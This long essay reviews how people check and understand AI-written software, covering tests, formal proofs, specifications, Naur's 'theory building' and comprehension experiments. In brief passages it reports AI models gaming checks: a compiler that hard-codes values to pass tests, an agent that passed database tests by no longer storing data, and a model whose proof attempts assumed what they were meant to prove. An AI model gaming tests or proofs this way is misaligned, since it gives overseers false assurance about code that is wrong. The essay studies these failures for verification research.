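A rule is useful only if there is reason to think the output follows it. *TinyMonOS* (2026) reports that 16 Claude agents wrote a 100,000-line C compiler for Anthropic that can build the Linux operating system, in nearly 2,000 sessions and at a cost of about $20,000. The paper's own agent wrote an operating system as well as the compiler and other tools that build it. Anthropic's compiler has the same definition of C to follow as any other, but Leo de Moura, who created the proof-checking language Lean, writes in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that it "hard-codes values to satisfy the test suite"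 and won't generalise. Older compilers have been used for decades, but code that an agent has just written has no such record, so any confidence in it must come from checks.

### What each check rules out

In *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development*, Chen and Cheng (2026) treat the model as unreliable, as a policy that holds however good models become, and rely on the checks around it. They built a project-management system this way, with about 1,300 generated tests and 28 automatic gates that can each stop a change. In *The New Compiler Stack*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) survey 159 studies that apply language models to compiler work and likewise find that any workflow in which a model rewrites code directly needs a separate step to validate the result.

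Tests are the most common check. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, so it rules out only the programs that fail on that input. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, mentions an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data and still passed the tests.

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured how much tests miss. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since overtaken, 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects. Its fixes passed all the hidden tests in 85.0% of cases. They then had other models search for inputs on which an accepted fix behaved differently from the human-written one. Only 58.2% of the 500 fixes also passed this check, so it overturned nearly a third of those that had passed the tests. This may overstate the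 errors, because the reports were often vague and some of the rejected fixes may have followed a reasonable reading that differed from the project's.

A property-based test covers more cases. The programmer states something that should hold for every input, and a tool checks it on thousands of random ones. *The Specification Spectrum* gives the example of testing a sorting function by checking that no item in the result is larger than the next. This test would catch many broken sorting functions, but a function that always returned an empty list would pass, because an empty list has no items out of order.

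Type checkers work without running the program. A type describes the kind of value a piece of data may be, and the checker rejects code that treats the data as another kind. In some languages, the hospital could define a payment notice as either an original or a correction, and the checker would reject any code that handled only originals. This check covers every run of the program, but it would have helped only an engineer who had already thought of corrections.

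Programmers can also limit the model's choices by having it write in a domain-specific language, a small language for a single field that usually comes with a validator to reject malformed code. *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* (2026), an essay on Martin Fowler's website, describes one for testing systems that run on several computers at once. A test in this language lists the servers and clients, the connections between them, and what each client does. If the model has a client act before connecting it to a server, the code doesn't compile, and the error message identifies the faulty step so that the model can correct it without help. A person can read the finished test as a description of an experiment, whereas the same test in ordinary Java is full of incidental steps that each need checking.

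Some of the compiler research that Zhang and colleagues survey takes this approach furthest. The model only selects from a list of transformations that the compiler already offers, and the compiler carries them out, so any valid selection preserves the program's meaning. But the model can never find a transformation that isn't on the list. The small language for tests is similarly limited, and somebody has to design and maintain it. Its validator also can't check whether a well-formed test is the one the engineer wanted.

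### Code that comes with a proof

The proof in the last thought experiment is an example of formal verification, an old technique that used to take too much work for most software. In *Prediction* (2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann gives the standard example, the core of the seL4 operating system. It had 8,700 lines of C, and proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

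Models have changed the price. In early 2026, agents running Claude rewrote zlib, a compression library that countless programs use, in Lean. They also proved a theorem about their version, lean-zip, which in ordinary notation reads:

decompress(compress(d, level)) = d, for all data d under one gigabyte and every compression level

A test could check this for one file at a time, but the proof covers all of them. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a researcher had Claude attack lean-zip with malformed files, without telling it that the code had been verified. In more than 105 million runs, Claude found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found two faults elsewhere. One was in the part that reads archive files, which nobody had tried to prove correct and which a 156-byte file could crash by giving an impossibly large size for its contents.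 The other was in the support code that every Lean program runs on.

The same essay draws a parallel with CompCert, a C compiler whose central parts come with proofs of correctness. Researchers who tested it in 2011 found bugs in an unproved part but none in the proved optimisation steps.

Bigger programs followed within months. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small operating system written by people. Claude Code wrote much of the proof, which runs to about 1.6 million lines for 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The project took 102 days and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. The two researchers relied on a checker instead of inspecting the proof themselves, but they planned the work in detail, and their prompts were about three times as long as their paper. Their theorem differs from seL4's, so the effort behind the two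 proofs is only roughly comparable.

Programmers stopped reading machine code because they trusted compilers. A proof like this one makes that trust unnecessary, because it is about the bytes that the processor runs.

Agents find it harder to write a whole program together with its proofs than to prove statements about existing code. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), the best model succeeded on 38% of 4,006 small tasks in Lean. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan and Kan (2026) had a general coding agent prove all 318 statements about one existing code library. Earlier provers had managed barely one in eight. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) set a harder exercise in *Vero*, with 43 multi-file projects. People had set the formal specifications, and the agents had to write all the code and prove that it met every one. The best configuration, which used GPT-5.5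 with 90 minutes per project, met 87.3% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. Newer models would presumably complete more.

Agents also try to bypass the checker. Graders rejected as cheating 14% of GPT-5.5's attempts at the specifications it failed to meet, for example because it assumed what it was supposed to prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, therefore advises readers to run further tests on AI-generated Lean code before relying on it.

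### Whether the specification is right

A proof shows that code meets a specification, but the specification can be wrong. The software newsletter Computer Things gives the example of a function named "inc", short for increment, that subtracts one from a number instead of adding one. If the specification says only that the function takes an integer and returns an integer, the function is provably correct.

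The hospital engineer could have made the same mistake by asking for a proof that, for every payment notice, the program claims the bill minus the payment on that notice. The original $300 claim and the extra $250 claim both satisfy that statement, so the proof would have succeeded and the second insurer would still have overpaid.

When a model also writes the specification, errors in the specification can go unnoticed. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) collect several cases in *The proof is in the spec*. Their employer sells verification services, but the cases come from other people's research. In one, researchers gave a model a deliberately false statement to translate into Lean, that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 5 × 9, or 45. The model's translation restricted x to whole numbers. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the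 false statement became provable. In another case, Claude was asked to describe how Etcd, a widely used database, keeps its copies in agreement. It returned essentially the textbook description of the method Etcd is based on. This description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code.

In an experiment by Ma and colleagues, an agent that had to write its own formal specification and prove its fix against it did no better than it did without one (85.6% at best, against 85.0%). Only 56% of its specifications passed an audit, usually because they covered only part of what the problem report required. When the researchers supplied a correct formal specification, the success rate rose to 95%, and nearly all of those fixes also passed verification. With a correct specification in structured English, 97.8% of fixes passed the tests, but only 80.0% also passed the audit.

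But the pipeline that wrote the correct specifications had the correct fixes as input. The result is good evidence that an exact specification helps a model a great deal, but not evidence that anyone could have written one before the problem was solved.

People also need to be able to read the specification. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used a team of agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proof depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain specifications and a description of how the processor behaves. That is about one line for every 250 lines of proof, but it is still as long as a book and written for specialists.

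Some properties take far less reading because they are the same for every program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The whole effort ran to 180 million lines, according to Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved the programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for inputs under 64 megabytes on a modelled computer. People can want this property without knowing what a library is for. But because the property doesn't depend on a program's purpose, billing software could have it and still send every claim twice.

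How much a proof saves therefore depends on how much shorter the specification is than the code. De Moura expects writing specifications to become the engineer's main work and considers it easier than writing efficient code. A slow program that is obviously right can serve as the specification for a fast one. *The Specification Spectrum* argues instead that a complete formal specification of a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the application. They are probably both right about different software. Compression has a one-line specification because the result is simple to state, however intricate the method. Billing consists mostly of rules invented by insurers or ministries, and a complete statement of them might be nearly as long as the program.

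The engineer can still benefit without a complete statement. She could have asked for a proof that the two insurers together never pay more than the bill. On the $1,000 bill they paid $750 and $550, a total of $1,300, so no such proof existed for the program she shipped. Random tests of the same property would have missed the fault if she had generated only bills with one notice, whereas a proof must cover every sequence of notices the program accepts. She would have discovered that corrections were a problem without having thought of them first, but she would still have had to find out what the hospital owes the second insurer when a correction arrives.

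## What it means to understand a program

When the second insurer complained, the hospital engineer could read the nine files, the tests, her own request and probably a log of the agent's steps. Premise 4 implies that none of these could substitute for having made the program's choices herself.

Engineers who hold this view often appeal to *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), by the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur. He thought that the main thing programmers produce is knowledge in their own heads, which he called the theory of the program, and that the program text and documentation are secondary.

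### A theory in the programmer's head

Naur took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's book *The Concept of Mind* (1949). In Ryle's sense, a person has a theory of something if she can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. People can fish or tell jokes well without having such a theory. Doing something well does not consist in following rules either, because people can follow a rule well or badly, so they would need further rules for following the rules, and so on forever. To have Newton's theory of mechanics, a person must see that it covers both pendulums and planets. Naur thought nobody could write down criteria for recognising such similarities, just as nobody could write them down for recognising a face or a tune.

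A programmer who has the theory of a program can therefore do more than its documentation alone would allow. She can explain which part of the program deals with which part of the world, and what the program leaves out. She can justify the design of each part. When somebody wants a change, she can see how it resembles something the program already does, and build on that.

Suppose the hospital's software could already withdraw a claim after a clerk typed the wrong amount. A programmer with the theory would see that a corrected payment is the same kind of event, so she would have the software withdraw the $300 claim and send one for $250. A programmer without the theory might add a special check for second notices. Either change could stop the double claims, but Naur held that a program stays in good order only if every change is grounded in its theory.

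His main evidence was a story about a compiler. Group A had written it, and group B used it as the starting point for a compiler for a slightly larger language on another computer. Group B received the annotated program text, full documentation, written discussions of the design and personal advice. In several major cases, its members still proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's simplicity, even though the existing structure already offered what they needed and the documentation discussed it at length. Group A spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it entirely ineffective.

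Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. The program may keep running, and people notice that it is dead only when they want a change and nobody can respond intelligently. He called re-establishing the theory from documentation alone "strictly impossible", and advised a new team to discard the old text and solve the problem again. The hospital's new feature was dead in this sense from the start, because no team ever had its theory.

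Naur was writing about human teams, so his essay needs some additions to become an argument against delegation. The argument then goes roughly as follows. People can change a program safely only while somebody has its theory, and nobody can get that theory from code and documents. People get it by programming, which an engineer who delegates the code doesn't do. The model has no theory either, so the program is already dead, in Naur's sense, when it ships.

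Most people in this dispute accept the starting point, though Naur supported it only with cases he had seen or heard about. At least one striking case counts against it. The programmer Paul Dix, whom Simon Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, describes a million lines of code that AI wrote and then refined over a couple of months, until the program ran reliably on millions of developers' machines. The agents could check their work against an existing program, without relying on anybody's understanding of the new code. Dix thinks people make too much of this advantage, but the hospital didn't have it, because it had no older program that handled corrections properly.

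### Where the theory comes from

Naur never claimed that people get a theory only by writing code. He used "programming" to mean all of design and implementation, and said that theory building has no fixed order of steps. He thought newcomers should work closely with people who already have the theory and discuss with them how the program relates to the world.

His other main example was a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who installed it and diagnosed its faults had worked with it full time for years, starting when it was still being designed. They easily solved problems that had defeated other programmers, who had the documentation and full guidance. Naur attributes their knowledge to this long, close contact and not to having written the system.

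*The Nature of Technical Debt in Research Software* (2026) supports this broader view. Its interviews indicated that people develop the theory together, through the source code and the list of open issues. Some know the science, while others know the software or how it runs in practice.

Premise 4 is thus stronger than anything in Naur, because people can come to understand choices they didn't make. A better argument starts from an image of Ryle's, which *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" and then come back* (Dave Gauer, 2025) quotes at length. A farmer can stroll along a path he has made, but to make it he had to dig and fetch gravel. Similarly, a person who has a theory can move easily between its parts, but building it was a different kind of work. An engineer can follow an agent's summary of nine files from start to finish and still be unable to answer a question that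 the summary doesn't cover.

Programmers can also build a theory of a program by debugging it or reviewing it carefully, so delegation doesn't prevent understanding, but it does make the work optional. Spinellis, in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, points out that a programmer working by hand on unfamiliar code probably won't make progress until she understands it. With an agent, she can make progress without understanding it. Osmani, in *comprehension debt*, argues that reviewing a colleague's code used to force people to understand it, and that it spread knowledge through the team. Agents produce too much code for this to work, and their code looks clean enough that reviewers trust it before they understand it.

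Goedecke, in *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, thinks a conscientious programmer who uses agents still keeps a theory of the program, though a less detailed one. He runs two or three agents at once and checks whether their work fits his picture of the whole system. He rejects about 80% of it because it doesn't fit. He reviews the rest carefully and includes about half of it in a change he proposes, so he uses roughly 10% of what the agents produce. He argues that he would accept most of their output if the theory weren't his own.

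That is good evidence that he has a theory, but weaker evidence that he got it this way, because he used to write every line by hand and may be drawing on what he learned then. His method also depends on the agents being wrong most of the time. As they improve, he will presumably reject less of their work, and accepting it takes less thought than working out what an agent has missed.

Willison had a different experience when he skipped the review. In a passage that the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey quotes in a talk, he describes generating whole features from prompts without looking at the code, and then getting lost in his own projects. Neither man ran a controlled comparison, but both accounts suggest that the theory depends on how much of the code a person examines, not on who typed it.

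### Whether text can carry a theory

Naur's claim that nobody can get the theory from code and documents is harder to defend. His compiler story concerns one set of documents and one group of readers. In *Holding A Theory*, Dominic Fox observes that the documents contained what group B missed. He infers that its members didn't know which parts mattered for their task, and thinks better documents could have led them to those parts. In his view, people, organisations, source files, documentation and running systems each hold part of a theory.

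Donald Knuth, the computer scientist who proposed "literate programming", wanted programmers to write code and an explanatory essay together because he believed that good prose could convey a program's theory very well. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (Burke, 2026) describes a language built on this idea for both people and agents, but doesn't yet test whether it helps either.

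Naur's position was also less strict than "strictly impossible" suggests. He went on to write that reviving a dead program is costly at best and may lead to a theory that differs from the original. People can therefore build some theory from the text, even if they can't recover the old one. That may be enough for the hospital engineer, who needs to understand the nine files well enough to repair them but doesn't need to know what, if anything, the agent had in mind.

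Monperrus (2026), in *Knowledge as Code*, explicitly disagrees with Naur. He argues that since agents remember nothing between sessions, the theory must live outside their minds, mainly in the code. Code also has advantages over a programmer's memory, because anyone can inspect it and run it to see whether it still holds. The hospital could add a test that sends a $700 notice, then a $750 correction, and checks that the second insurer ends up owing $250. The test would still fail if somebody brought the double claim back years later, after everybody involved had left.

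Monperrus analysed 29,260 sessions of his own coding agents to see how knowledge gets into code. About a quarter of the lines the agents wrote were in throwaway programs, run once to find something out, such as what an outside service returns. When he repeated a sample of these and other old checks, 109 gave an informative result, and the agent's original finding still held in 78 of those. The figures come from one researcher's projects, but they make it plausible that code can store many facts about the world.

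Code is less good at storing reasons. Monperrus concedes that nobody can execute a goal, a value or the reason behind a choice. Programmers have to put these in names and comments, which no test checks. Yet giving reasons is a large part of what Naur meant by having a theory. Agents need the theory to be in the code, but that doesn't show that anybody can put all of it there.

An agent without memory resembles a new team that has only the documents. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* describes a 2026 experiment on a small project with two interchangeable login modules, only one of which the team had approved. Nothing in the code showed which one. Agents in a fresh session chose the wrong module in all five trials, but never did so when they could read a note from an earlier session. A top model did no better than a small one, because neither could infer the decision from the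 code. The short note supplied a part of the theory that the code lacked.

Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Stratum*, examined 852 changes, mostly bug fixes, to four open-source projects. For 47% of the pairs of files that programmers had changed together, they found no link between the two files in the code's structure. They attribute such pairs to shared conventions and other knowledge that the code doesn't make explicit. They then had one model investigate eight real bugs and leave notes for a smaller model that started with no memory. The smaller model identified the file at fault in 21 of 24 trials with the notes, compared with 6 without them. But the notes were about the same bugs, so the first model had largely given it the answers. When the researchers instead gave the smaller model the entire text of the project, which was possible only because the two projects involved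 were small, it succeeded in 14 of 16 trials.

The general guidance that programmers write for agents seems to help less. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues tested the kind of instruction file that more than 60,000 public projects now include in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026). Agents followed the instructions, and tested and explored more as a result, but didn't perform significantly better. Overall, text seems able to convey particular facts and decisions well, but none of these experiments tested what group B got wrong, choosing the change that fits the design from several that would work.

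Agents make Naur's advice to start again much easier to follow. An engineer can read Monperrus's short specification for a coding agent in less than five minutes, and regenerating a program that small costs almost nothing. But Naur recommended starting again because the new team would build a theory while solving the problem. A team that leaves the rewrite to an agent may understand the new program text no better than the old one.

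### Whether a model can have one

Gauer thinks a model can't have the theory of a program. If it could, the engineer could perhaps ask it whatever she needed to know. Gauer reads Ryle as saying that the text people write after building a theory can never be the theory. A model trains only on text, so it takes in the results of people's work without doing the work that develops a theory. He writes that "the appearance of a thing is not the thing," so a model may seem able to explain and justify a program without having the theory.

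Ryle's work gives Gauer's argument only awkward support. His book is largely an attack on the idea that intelligent behaviour needs a hidden inner process behind it, and he defined having a theory by what a person can do. If a model could reliably explain a program, justify it and fit changes into its design, it would seem to meet Ryle's definition, and Gauer would need some further account of what makes a theory real. If present models can't do these things reliably, that may not be true of later ones.

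Gauer's description of how models learn also fits a chatbot better than a coding agent, which runs programs and sees what happens. Goedecke reports that agents' logs often show them guessing how a system works, trying to confirm the guess and revising it. When he debugs something, he usually races against one or more agents, and sometimes they win. He doesn't believe anyone can debug a million-line program without building a theory of it. But he allows that agents may only be matching the code to similar programs in their training data, or building local theories that are good enough for one change.

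There is also some evidence from inside the models. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) recorded the internal activity of two mid-sized models as they edited real programs, and trained simple classifiers on it. The classifiers scored up to 0.83 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) at telling programs that passed their tests from programs that failed. They also predicted the results of edits better than chance up to about 25 steps before the agent made them. So the models contain information about the program's current state and the likely results of future edits. Some of this information may only reflect how hard the task is, and knowing that a program will probably fail is much less than being able to justify its design.

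According to Goedecke, agents can't keep a theory. Burke explains that using a model doesn't change it, so any continuity comes from feeding earlier text back in. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) describes agents' "memory" as often little more than an index of text files. Goedecke concludes that agents are always in the position of Naur's new team, which has the text of a dead program and nobody to ask about it.

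An agent needs only minutes to build a theory that would take a person much longer, but each session may arrive at a somewhat different theory and make changes that fit it. Twenty sessions could then do to a program in a month what group B's successors did in ten years. Goedecke himself says local theories work only if people don't layer too many of them on top of each other.

One response is to divide the knowledge. *Skills for the future software profession* (2026) expects agents to hold the knowledge of software engineering and people to hold the knowledge of the organisation. But Naur's theory consists largely of the connection between the two. At the hospital, the agent had the code and somebody in the billing office surely knew that insurers correct their payments, but the double claim happened because nobody connected these facts.

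### What a team has to understand

So far the argument has treated understanding as something one person has or lacks. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, looks at the whole team. Engineers have long used "technical debt" for shortcuts in code that make later changes more expensive. She adds two other kinds of debt:

| Debt | Where it lives | What is wrong | A possible example at the hospital |
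|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Code | Past choices make the code hard to change | Three of the nine files each calculate the remainder in their own way |
| Cognitive | People | The team's shared understanding has worn away | Nobody can explain the second claim |
| Intent | Documents, tests and other records | Goals, limits and reasons are missing or out of date | Nobody wrote down what the second insurer owes after a correction |

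One kind of debt can lead to another. If nobody records what a program is for, newcomers can't form an accurate picture of it, so they write worse code, which is harder to understand. But the debts can also move in opposite directions. An agent could merge the three calculations overnight, which would reduce the technical debt but leave the team understanding the program no better than before. Storey thinks AI may often have this effect.

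She developed the idea after teaching a course in which student teams built products quickly. By about the eighth week, one team could hardly make a simple change without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but she found that nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts should work together. The story illustrates the idea well but doesn't show that AI was the cause, because student teams could get into this state without AI.

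Storey treats cognitive debt as a property of the team because no single person needs to understand everything. A team can change its software safely if its members understand enough between them and know whom to ask. Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, accordingly define the debt as the gap between what people understand and what their work requires them to understand. The hospital engineer's ignorance of the nine files would have mattered much less if one of her colleagues had studied them.

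This answers part of a common reply to Naur, that nobody ever understood a whole large system anyway. Surfing Complexity's *Nobody knows how the whole system works* (2026) takes an example from the engineering professor Louis Bucciarelli. He heard a speaker complain that few Americans know how their telephone works, and wondered whether anyone does, given the routing, the satellites, the noise suppression and the company's finances. The same doubt applies to what happens when someone types a web address and presses enter. Storey agrees that nobody understands the whole of such a system, and notes that researchers were already describing this in the 1980s.

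A reader of the Surfing Complexity essay gives an example of a system that nobody understood in full. In 1977 he was on a team building a digital telephone switch, and its members didn't know the many special cases of older equipment. The company lent them George, a veteran telephone engineer who could answer their questions about signalling. All day, programmers went to his office, described a sequence of signals and asked what should happen next. He thought for a bit or looked it up in his binders, and they put the answer into the code.

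Simon Wardley, a writer on business strategy, argues in a comment on the same essay that delegation to models breaks this arrangement. An executive who never reads code relies on a chain of people, at least one of whom understands it or could. Generated code, he writes, replaces that chain with a system that produces plausible explanations after the fact. This goes a little too far, because a programmer can still work out what the hospital's nine files do, much as people do with old software whose makers have left. Until she does, though, nobody understands them.

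In *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, Haldar argues that some of this debt is worth taking on. People borrow to buy houses decades earlier than they otherwise could, and a start-up may sensibly give up understanding for speed. He also sees the history of programming as a series of abstractions that let people forget the layer below, and without these abstractions people couldn't hold a theory of anything large in their heads. His rule is to understand the right layer in enough detail for the decision at hand. That seems right, but it doesn't excuse the hospital engineer, because the rules for claims were the layer she was responsible for, and there was no more dependable layer between her and the code that applied them.

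Storey regards cognitive debt as an old problem that can now build up faster and is harder to notice. Programmers form at least a partial picture of the code they write, even when it is messy, but they can accept generated code without forming one. She also cites Shaw and Nave's finding that people who adopt an AI's answers with little scrutiny become more confident even when the AI is wrong. A team may therefore believe it understands its software until a change produces a result nobody expected.

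Practitioners describe much the same thing. Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 blog posts, articles and other sources, and found reports of lost understanding that went unnoticed because the code worked and passed its tests. They aimed to describe these reports, not count them, and many writers on the subject were responding to Storey. The review is good evidence that some teams have this problem, but it doesn't show how common the problem is or how much faster the debt grows with AI.

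In *Cognitive debt*, Storey suggests that teams might require at least one person to understand each AI-generated change fully before it ships. This is a weaker requirement than premise 4's, because that person could have designed, reviewed or debugged the change without writing it. Haldar is wary of relying on people in this way. He cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on industrial automation, which describes operators who had to step in when a mostly automatic plant failed, but who had lost the routine work that kept them in practice. A programmer who mainly reviews code is in a similar position, and experiments can measure how much she understands after reading an agent's code.

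## How well people understand code a model wrote for them

Until recently, hardly any researchers had measured how well programmers understand code they have just produced. Many experiments had tested comprehension, meaning how well a person can work out what a piece of code does and why, but they usually used code somebody else had written. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, went through a survey of 95 such experiments and found none that tested participants on their own code. There seemed little need to check, because people generally assumed that programmers understand the code they write.

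A programmer can now finish a task and pass every test without writing a line of code. According to premise 4, she did not make the program's choices and so does not understand it. If that is right, she should perform poorly with code a model generated for her, and no better than she would with a stranger's.

### Finding planted errors

Oertel and colleagues tested this on 35 students, university staff and professional developers who knew at least basic Java. Each participant had three small tasks: removing the last line break from a text, turning a percentage into a grade, and calculating an invoice from the type of customer and the size of the order. They solved one task without AI and another with a chatbot, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which task went with which condition. They also told participants that the study was about code quality and efficiency,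 so nobody studied the code to prepare for a test.

Once a participant's solutions had passed a set of checks, the experimenter put four errors into each, for example by turning a plus into a minus, reversing a condition or changing a number by one. The programs still ran but gave wrong results. For the third task, participants received a finished program they had never seen, with five errors in it. They then looked for the errors in all three programs.

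| | Written without AI | Produced with the chatbot | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Seconds per error, raw average | 37.1 | 60.4 | 108.5 |
| Seconds per error, modelled | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |

The modelled times allow for differences between people and tasks, and give less weight to a few very slow searches. On these times, authors were 54.7 seconds per error faster than strangers, and people who had used the chatbot were 45.6 seconds faster:

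(87.2 − 41.6) / (87.2 − 32.5) = 45.6 / 54.7 ≈ 83%

People who produced code with a model therefore kept about 83% of the advantage of having written it themselves. The figure is 67% when calculated from the raw times and 61% when calculated from the share of errors found. People needed an estimated 22% less time per error in code they had written than in generated code, but the data are compatible with anything from 1% to 38%.

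The result for unseen code counts against premise 4 as stated. Participants had made none of the choices in that code, but they found two thirds of the errors in about four minutes. Their markings were less reliable, since one in eight of the lines they marked as wrong was correct, compared with about one in 30 for the code they had produced by either method. But they clearly understood a good deal of the unseen code. The weaker claim that people understand code better when they write it than when they have a model write it can still be defended.

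Part of the remaining advantage comes from memory. Participants said they found 59% of the errors in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% for the chatbot's code. A person can notice that a line has changed without knowing what it does. All of this also happened within one session, and a programmer who returns to her own code after a year may have lost much of that advantage.

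Participants also worked faster with the chatbot, solving a task in about 14 and a half minutes instead of nearly 25. They then needed only half a minute longer to search for errors, but they missed one error in five instead of one in nine. In real software, an unnoticed error can waste far more than the ten minutes saved.

An engineer who uses a current agent may well keep less than 83% of the advantage. Each task needed only a single method, a short block of code with one job, and participants moved the chatbot's answers into the program by hand. The chatbot ran on Qwen3-32B, a small model, with its reasoning mode switched off. When the researchers gave it only the description of the grade task, its first attempt failed in all ten trials. Participants therefore had to find the errors, and five said that the mistakes they had made while programming later showed them where to look. A current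 agent would presumably solve all three tasks on the first attempt and leave nothing to repair. Oertel and colleagues suggest that a stronger model could also have the opposite effect, because its code may be closer to what the programmer expects.

The researchers had damaged a correct hospital program, and participants had to spot the damage. The billing software had a different kind of fault, because the agent had written it as if every bill had only one payment notice. An engineer could find every reversed condition and misplaced plus sign in those nine files without asking whether a second notice might arrive.

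### Questions about one's own program

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) came closer to present practice in *(Im)Paired Programming* by giving people an agent. They gave 54 computer science students 50 minutes to build a website for "zic-zac-zoe", a version of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Each player places two symbols per turn and wins by filling a row or column. The researchers did not tell the students that questions would follow.

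Half of the students worked with an agent that edited their files directly, summarised its changes and let them accept or reject them. The other half had a chatbot that could not see their files and had instructions to refuse to build the game. It offered help with syntax and at most five lines of generic code at a time, so these students had to write the program themselves or adapt the snippets. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, released in April 2025.

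The main difference between the groups was whether the model or the student wrote the program. Both groups could consult a model, so the experiment does not compare AI with no AI. The researchers chose the restricted chatbot partly because people who are supposed to work without AI often use it anyway.

Each student then answered 12 questions about their own program, seeing only the snippets of it included in the questions. A language model wrote the questions for each program, and the researchers checked samples of them.

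| Question | Agent group | Chatbot group |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these named parts are in your code? | 70.1% | 79.3% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59.3% | 96.0% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63.0% | 86.0% |
| What would happen if this piece of code changed? | 74.1% | 75.0% |

Averaged over the four types, the agent group scored about 67% and the chatbot group about 84%. When asked to pick its own code from two snippets, the agent group did barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. But this mostly tests memory, and a programmer can understand a program without remembering which of two equivalent loops it contains. The question about purpose is better evidence of a loss of understanding, and the agent group scored 23 percentage points lower than the chatbot group on it.

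On the last question, the two groups scored almost the same. This is awkward for critics of delegation, because predicting the effect of a change is close to what premise 4 means by understanding. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved but not the code behind it. Both groups got a quarter of the answers wrong, so the questions can't have been very easy. But each student answered only three of them, about one small website, which is not enough to conclude that people who use agents can still predict the effects of a change as well as those who don't.

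The agent group also had more to remember. Its files of game logic averaged 125 lines, against 83 in the chatbot group, because the agent had completed more of the game. Balepur and colleagues found that the completeness of the game did not explain the gap in scores, but this doesn't rule out file length as an explanation. Among the agent users, those with shorter files scored better, so some of the gap may come from how much code the agent wrote rather than from the fact that an agent wrote it.

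### Changing the program afterwards

Programmers need to use their understanding to change the program, and answering questions tests this only indirectly. Balepur and colleagues gave each student another 20 minutes to add a new way to win, colours for the symbols and a reset button. This time all the students had only the restricted chatbot.

The former agent users did about as well as the others. The best estimate puts them 3.8 percentage points ahead, but anything from 16 points behind to 24 ahead would fit the data. Balepur and colleagues explain the near tie by two effects that almost cancel out. The agent users started with a better version of the game, which was worth 17.7 points, but they understood it less well, which cost them 20.4 points. Another 6.5 points in their favour fit neither explanation and may be chance:

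17.7 − 20.4 + 6.5 = 3.8

If the better start is taken away, the result reverses, and on these estimates the agent users end up about 14 points behind.

Whether to adjust for agent users' better start depends on the question. An engineer who uses an agent keeps that advantage, so the near tie is the relevant result if she wants to know how the next change will go. The adjusted result compares agent users and chatbot users whose first versions were equally good. But a student who did as well by hand as others did with an agent was probably an unusually able programmer. The researchers used a 12-question quiz to adjust for ability, which can correct for this only in part.

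The reversal may be more informative about later changes, because a better start helps only once, while a poor grasp of the program could hinder every change that follows. But the engineer would normally have her agent for those changes too. Her own understanding matters most when the agent can't make a change, or when she has to judge whether it has made the right one.

*Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) took the tool away more completely. Its 21 students added a registration feature to an online shop with nearly 250 files. About half could use ChatGPT, and the rest had only ordinary web searches. Everyone then had to add a similar login feature with no outside help. Three people finished it, one from the ChatGPT group and two from the other. The login task was so hard for both groups that the result can't show which was better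 prepared.

### Studies that found little difference

Alakmeh and colleagues also had the students sketch the relevant parts of the system and answer questions about them. After the registration task, the students who had used ChatGPT scored 59% and the others scored 62%. With 21 people, that difference is far too small to show that using ChatGPT affected their understanding.

*Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that completes code and answers questions in a chat. The researchers asked 15 graduate students to add two features to an existing 3,818-line web application, the first without Copilot and the second with it. Copilot halved the time they needed for the first step and raised the average number of tests they passed from 4.2 to 7.2 out of 13. Their scores on questions about the application changed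 little, from 52% to 48%.

| Study | People | What the test covered | Model wrote much of the new code | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
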